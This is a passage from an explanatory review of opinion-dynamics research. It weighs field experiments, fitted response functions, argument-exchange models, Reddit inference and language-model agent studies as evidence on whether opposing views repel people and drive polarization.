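The best-known evidence for repulsion in politics comes from Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They paid randomly chosen American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from liberal politicians, commentators and organisations for Republicans, and from conservative ones for Democrats. Republicans' answers to a policy survey became more conservative. Democrats' answers became slightly more liberal, but this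 change was too small to distinguish from chance.

In this experiment people did move away from the side they heard, and unlike the Groningen experiment, it used real politics over several weeks. But participants saw a stream of messages from prominent partisans, some of whom they probably already disliked, rather than a neutral report of another person's opinion. They might have reacted to the tone or to the reminder of party conflict. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the distance between opinions caused the shift, or that a liberal friend would have had the same effect as a liberal politician.

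Later field experiments have not found a general tendency of this kind. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people's feelings toward the opposing party less negative but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their attitudes became more moderate.

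News reports contain more information and probably less open hostility than partisan posts, which may explain why people responded to them differently. None of these field experiments varied the distance between opinions separately from party identity. To test the backfire rule in politics, researchers would have to show people near and distant opinions, with and without a party label, and include a control group that answers twice without seeing any opinion.

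## Models fitted to measured influence

In a model with a backfire rule, whether more contact between opponents reduces or increases polarization depends on how far apart two people must be before one repels the other. Researchers have therefore tried to measure people's responses instead of assuming them. They have found mostly attraction, with some favouring of one's own side and little repulsion. The fitted models usually end in agreement or a lopsided majority, but the measured effects are small and other rules might fit the same data.

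### The response to a single argument

*Polarization on Social Media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024) first uses a simulation to show why the measurement matters. In the model, 50 agents start with random opinions between 0 and 1, and each hears only from a set number of agents whose opinions are closest to its own (its "filter bubble"). Large bubbles lead to consensus if only very distant views repel agents. If repulsion starts at a shorter distance, large bubbles bring opponents into contact, and the population splits between the ends of the scale. Showing social media users a wider range of views might therefore produce either result.

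Their response function has two parameters. An agent that hears a view at a signed distance $x$ from its own moves by

$$\alpha\,x\,\bigl(1-\gamma\,|x|\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the persuasiveness of the message and $\gamma$ sets how quickly influence weakens with distance. This is the earlier formula for averaging, discounting and backfire, with $c=1/\gamma$ and an overall strength added, so attraction turns into repulsion at a gap of $1/\gamma$.

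To estimate the parameters, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics, since repulsion should be easiest to find among people with strong opinions. They later excluded 35 who had rushed or paid little attention. Participants gave their opinion on development aid and on government tax deals with multinationals, read a short post for or against, and gave their opinion again. They also judged where the post's author stood.

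The average estimates were 0.21 for $\alpha$ and 0.26 for $\alpha\gamma$, which puts the turning point at a gap of about 0.8. They imply the following movements:

| Gap | Predicted movement |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 toward the author |
| 0.4 | 0.04 toward |
| 0.6 | 0.03 toward |
| 0.8 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 0.02 away |

Keijzer and colleagues call the evidence for repulsion weak. The evidence that the strength of influence depends on the distance between opinions is also weak, because a simpler model, in which people move a fixed fraction of the gap whatever its size, predicted the answers just as well. The study had no group that answered twice without reading a post, so regression to the mean may explain some of the movement.

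The wording of a post seemed to matter more than the distance between its author's opinion and the participant's. Some posts appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm, which tend to persuade people on the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to persuade people on the right. When the wording suited a participant's politics, the fitted model predicted movement toward the author at every distance. For the most right-wing participants, it predicted movement away from any post about fairness and harm, even one they largely agreed with. A week later, the wording no longer helped to predict the opinions of the 62 people who answered again. If anything, their attraction to the author's view had grown, and the estimated turning point was 0.73.

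A second study, with 272 participants, used posts that people in the first study had written. This time some participants read no post on one of the two topics, and their answers changed about as much as the answers of those who read one. The study therefore found no clear sign of attraction or repulsion.

Keijzer and colleagues then put the first study's estimates into their simulation, drawing new parameter values at each meeting to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. Over 10,000 runs, larger bubbles led to less polarization. Repulsion was too rare to overcome attraction. In a population spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 4% of random pairs are more than 0.8 apart, whereas 25% are more than 0.5 apart.

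That result depends on the even spread of opinions at the start. With the average estimates, two camps that began at 0.05 and 0.95 would push each other to the ends of the scale and stay there. The simulation also gives everyone an equal chance to speak, while in reality people with extreme views may speak more. The random draws represent uncertainty about the average response, not lasting differences between people, so the simulation would miss any effects that a few people who are always easily repelled could have.

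### Favouring arguments for one's own side

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, estimated how strongly people prefer arguments for their own side, using a 2017 online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Each participant gave their opinion of a way of generating electricity, such as coal or onshore wind, on a nine-point scale. They then read seven arguments for it and seven against, rated how persuasive each was, and gave their opinion again. Most supporters and most opponents found the arguments for their own side more persuasive, and the difference in ratings was largest among people with the most extreme opinions.

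In the model, there are four possible arguments for a technology and four against, and an agent believes some of each. Its opinion $o$ is the number of supporting arguments it believes minus the number of opposing ones, so it runs from −4 to 4. The agent accepts a new supporting argument with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta o}},$$

and a new opposing one with the remaining probability. At $\beta=0$ both have an even chance. At $\beta=0.5$, an agent with an opinion of 2 accepts 73% of new supporting arguments and 27% of new opposing ones.

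A balanced set of arguments affects such an agent in two ways. A supporter already believes most of the supporting arguments, so most of those that are new are on the other side, which makes the agent more moderate. But the agent is also more likely to accept the few new arguments for its own side. If every combination of arguments behind a given opinion is equally likely, the average change is

$$2\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta o}{2}\right)-\frac{o}{2}.$$

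For small $o$ the first term is about $\beta o$, so the agent becomes more extreme if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and more moderate if it is below.

| Opinion before | Change at $\beta=0$ | Change at $\beta=0.5$ | Change at $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.08 | +0.33 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −0.23 | +0.17 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −0.48 | −0.16 |

The value that best fitted the participants' changes of opinion was about 0.5, at the critical point. The best value was clearly lower for gas and biomass, and slightly above 0.5 for coal, solar and both kinds of wind power. Banisch and Shamon suggest that the longer public debate about coal, wind and solar power might explain the difference. If the strength of bias does vary by topic, that could also help explain why some experiments with mixed evidence find divergence and others don't.

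An estimate near 0.5 is hard to interpret because the table shows hardly any change at that value except for strong opinions. If participants had ignored all fourteen arguments and repeated their first answer, the best-fitting $\beta$ would have been 0.51, 0.55 and 0.65 for opinions of 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The fit is therefore good evidence against an unbiased model, which predicts large moves toward the middle, but it doesn't clearly distinguish moderate bias from indifference to the arguments. The persuasiveness ratings are more direct evidence of bias, although participants could find an argument weak without rejecting it.

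Banisch and Shamon then let agents exchange arguments in random pairs, with no preference for similar partners and no repulsion. The result depended on the bias:

- With no bias, 100 agents took about 5,000 steps on average to agree, usually on a moderate opinion.
- With a bias between 0.25 and 0.4, they agreed in fewer than 500 steps on average, and almost always on an extreme opinion.
- With a bias above 0.5, two extreme camps could form. Above 0.8 they almost always did, and they lasted longer the stronger the bias. In one run with 1,078 agents and a bias of 1.2, they lasted more than 10,000 steps before one camp won.

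Strong bias can therefore split a population even when everyone meets everyone else. But at the bias strength measured in the experiment, the model mostly predicts that people will quickly agree on either strong support or strong opposition, and that splits into two camps will be rare or brief.

Real opinion about these technologies was lopsided but far from unanimous. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, therefore added an outside source of random arguments, half for and half against. They compared the simulated opinions with those the same 1,078 people had reported on all six technologies. For each technology, some combination of bias and outside information reproduced the survey results almost exactly. The bias was again moderate and again lowest for gas and biomass, though the other four technologies ranked differently than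 in the experiment.

This agreement between individual and group data is encouraging, but it doesn't test how populations split, because none of the six surveyed distributions had two clear camps. Participants mostly opposed coal, mostly favoured wind, solar and biomass, and held a broad range of views on gas. The survey also recorded opinions only once, so it doesn't show how those opinions formed. Banisch and Shamon are fairly confident about moderate bias but less confident about how their agents influence one another, since other models might fit equally well.

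Surprisingly, balanced information made polarization easier in the extended model. Two camps formed at a lower level of bias when more of the arguments came from the outside source, because its steady supply from both sides kept giving each camp new arguments for its own view.

### Inferring influence from Reddit

Experiments record a response to one message or a short set of arguments. In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) tried to infer the response function from ten years of behaviour on Reddit (2008 to 2017). They studied 375 active users of the forum r/politics, along with 50 forums that attracted similar users. The data contain about 90,000 replies among these users but no direct statements of their opinions.

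The method treats a reply as a chance for influence and a post in a forum as a sign of the user's opinion. It assumes Jager and Amblard's rule, in which people move toward opinions within one threshold of their own and away from opinions beyond a second threshold. For a given pair of thresholds, an algorithm searches for the user opinions and forum positions that make the observed posts and replies most probable. Repeating the search with other thresholds shows which version of the rule fits best. On data simulated with known thresholds, the method nearly always identified the right version.

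Monti and colleagues compared four versions of the model on the Reddit data. The two that fit best were one in which agents accept a wide range of views and one in which agents ignore most views. The version with frequent repulsion was by far the least likely, and they concluded that backfire was negligible among these users.

Chen and colleagues object that what people express on Reddit may differ from what they privately believe. Someone might post in a hostile forum to argue, or keep quiet about a view that would attract downvotes. A private opinion could then harden without the data showing it.

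The inferred opinions are weakly related to behaviour. Users tended to receive slightly higher scores in forums that the model placed close to them, but the correlation between score and distance was only −0.13. The opinion scale also does not simply separate left from right. With the forum for Donald Trump's supporters fixed at 1, the model put r/Republican at 1.00 and r/progressive at 0.99, but it put r/Conservative at −1.00, beyond the forum for Bernie Sanders's supporters at −0.89.

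The parameter settings also limited how far repulsion could move opinions. Monti and colleagues fixed the movement after a repelling reply at one ten-thousandth of the gap between the two opinions, a tenth of the rate for attraction. There were about 240 replies per user, so even if every reply had repelled the average user from the opposite end of the scale, that user would have moved only about 0.05 in ten years, on a scale of length 2. The comparison must therefore depend mostly on who replied to whom and where people posted, and much less on whether opinions moved away from opponents'. It is some evidence against a model with frequent repulsion, but weak evidence about the effect of hearing an opposing view.

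*Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2024) addresses the same estimation problem, including for a population where leaders and followers have different thresholds. Better estimation would help, but any such method can only choose among the rules it is given, and one of them will still fit best even if none describes the true process.

### Why two camps don't reveal their cause

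The earlier group of eight agents ended with four at 0 and four at 1 under both the backfire rule with $c=0.5$ and biased assimilation with $b=2$, so no one could tell from a survey at the end which of the two rules the agents had followed.

A different experiment, in which the three agents who start at 0.8 hear only one another, would distinguish backfire from biased assimilation. Backfire agents would stay at 0.8, while agents under biased assimilation would drift to 1.

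In 2013, Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache published a model in which two camps form in another way, without repulsion. As Banisch and Shamon describe it, there are 30 arguments on each side of an issue, and an agent keeps only ten of the 60 in mind. Its opinion depends on how many of the ten support each side. When the agent hears a new argument, it forgets the one it has gone longest without hearing. Agents also prefer to talk to others with similar opinions, and if this preference is strong enough, the population splits into two extreme camps.

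Suppose A and B each remember seven arguments for a proposal and three against, with none in common. Both then have an opinion of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If B gives A a new supporting argument and A forgets an opposing one, A moves to 0.8. Averaging and backfire would both have left A at 0.7, since A and B already agreed.

In this example, A is just as likely to move down to 0.6. But if a circle of like-minded people happens to lose all its opposing arguments, its members can only get them back from outsiders, whom they rarely talk to. An extreme circle therefore tends to stay extreme, while moderate circles keep drifting as long as their members have different arguments to exchange.

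The following responses would distinguish this process from the backfire rule:

| A person talks to someone with | Backfire rule | Argument exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A very different opinion | Moves away | Usually moves closer, if the argument is new |
| The same opinion for the same reasons | Stays put | Stays put |
| The same opinion for different reasons | Stays put | May become more extreme or more moderate |

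The last row is the most useful, but to test it, researchers would need to record which arguments each person had in mind before and after the conversation, as well as their opinions. The German experiment came close. Participants reported which of the fourteen arguments they already knew, but they read the arguments alone and gave their opinion again only at the end. Existing evidence on the first row somewhat favours argument exchange. In the Groningen experiments, for example, students moved closer to distant opinions on average, although they usually saw only a number and no argument.

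Conversations with opponents should reduce polarization if people split because they exchange arguments mostly with their own side, but could make it worse if people split because distant views repel them.

Two camps can also form without any initial disagreement. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who belong to one of two groups and begin with almost no opinion about a neutral topic, such as lattes. Each person learns about others' beliefs and adjusts their own beliefs to be consistent with one another. For instance, someone who comes to associate lattes with the opposing group starts to dislike lattes. When social influence was strong enough, the two groups ended with opposite opinions, even though everyone could talk to everyone. Researchers would have to measure group loyalty and beliefs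 about the other group to recognise this process in real data, and a model with one opinion per agent includes neither.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers have replaced the fixed rule with a language model that reads messages and replies as a simulated person. Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that groups of these agents tended to agree on the scientifically accurate answer. When the prompts told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs, opinions fragmented. The prompts supplied the bias, as a formula does in an ordinary model, so the result doesn't show that people have this bias or how strong it is.

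Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how an analyst's conclusion influenced a language model's answers. They gave the model six records from a fictional archive and asked which of two invented entities the records favoured. In some trials, they also gave it an analyst's conclusion and the analyst's accuracy on twenty earlier questions. They then added contrary evidence until the model changed its answer. They calculated the strength and direction of the analyst's influence from the difference in the amount of evidence needed with and without the analyst.

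They made 550 such measurements in eleven fictional settings and compared them with a formula derived from Bayesian learning. The formula predicts that the model's opinion moves toward the conclusion of a trusted analyst and away from that of a distrusted one. The direction of the measured change matched this prediction in 94.7% of cases. A separate experiment, with 712 measurements, tested how trust changes. As the formula predicts, the model usually rated a speaker more reliable after a message that agreed with its stated opinion, and less reliable after one that disagreed. The direction matched the prediction in 86% of cases.

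These language-model agents sometimes move away from a message because of the analyst's track record, much like the earlier listener who thought a source inverted the truth. This can happen at any distance between the two opinions, whereas the backfire rule requires them to be far apart.

Caticha and colleagues also found that populations could split into opposed camps, but those populations consisted of 100 simple mathematical learners that followed the formula. Judging by the measurements, language models might behave similarly if they repeatedly exchanged opinions and updated their trust in one another. That would be relevant to groups of AI agents that work together.

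The language model's answers are not evidence about people. They depend on its training and the wording of the prompt, and in the archive task it had no reputation to protect, no friends on one side and no history with the analyst. People also rarely receive an exact accuracy score for someone they disagree with. Before using the result to choose a response function for people, researchers would have to find the same pattern in human participants given the same records and analysts.
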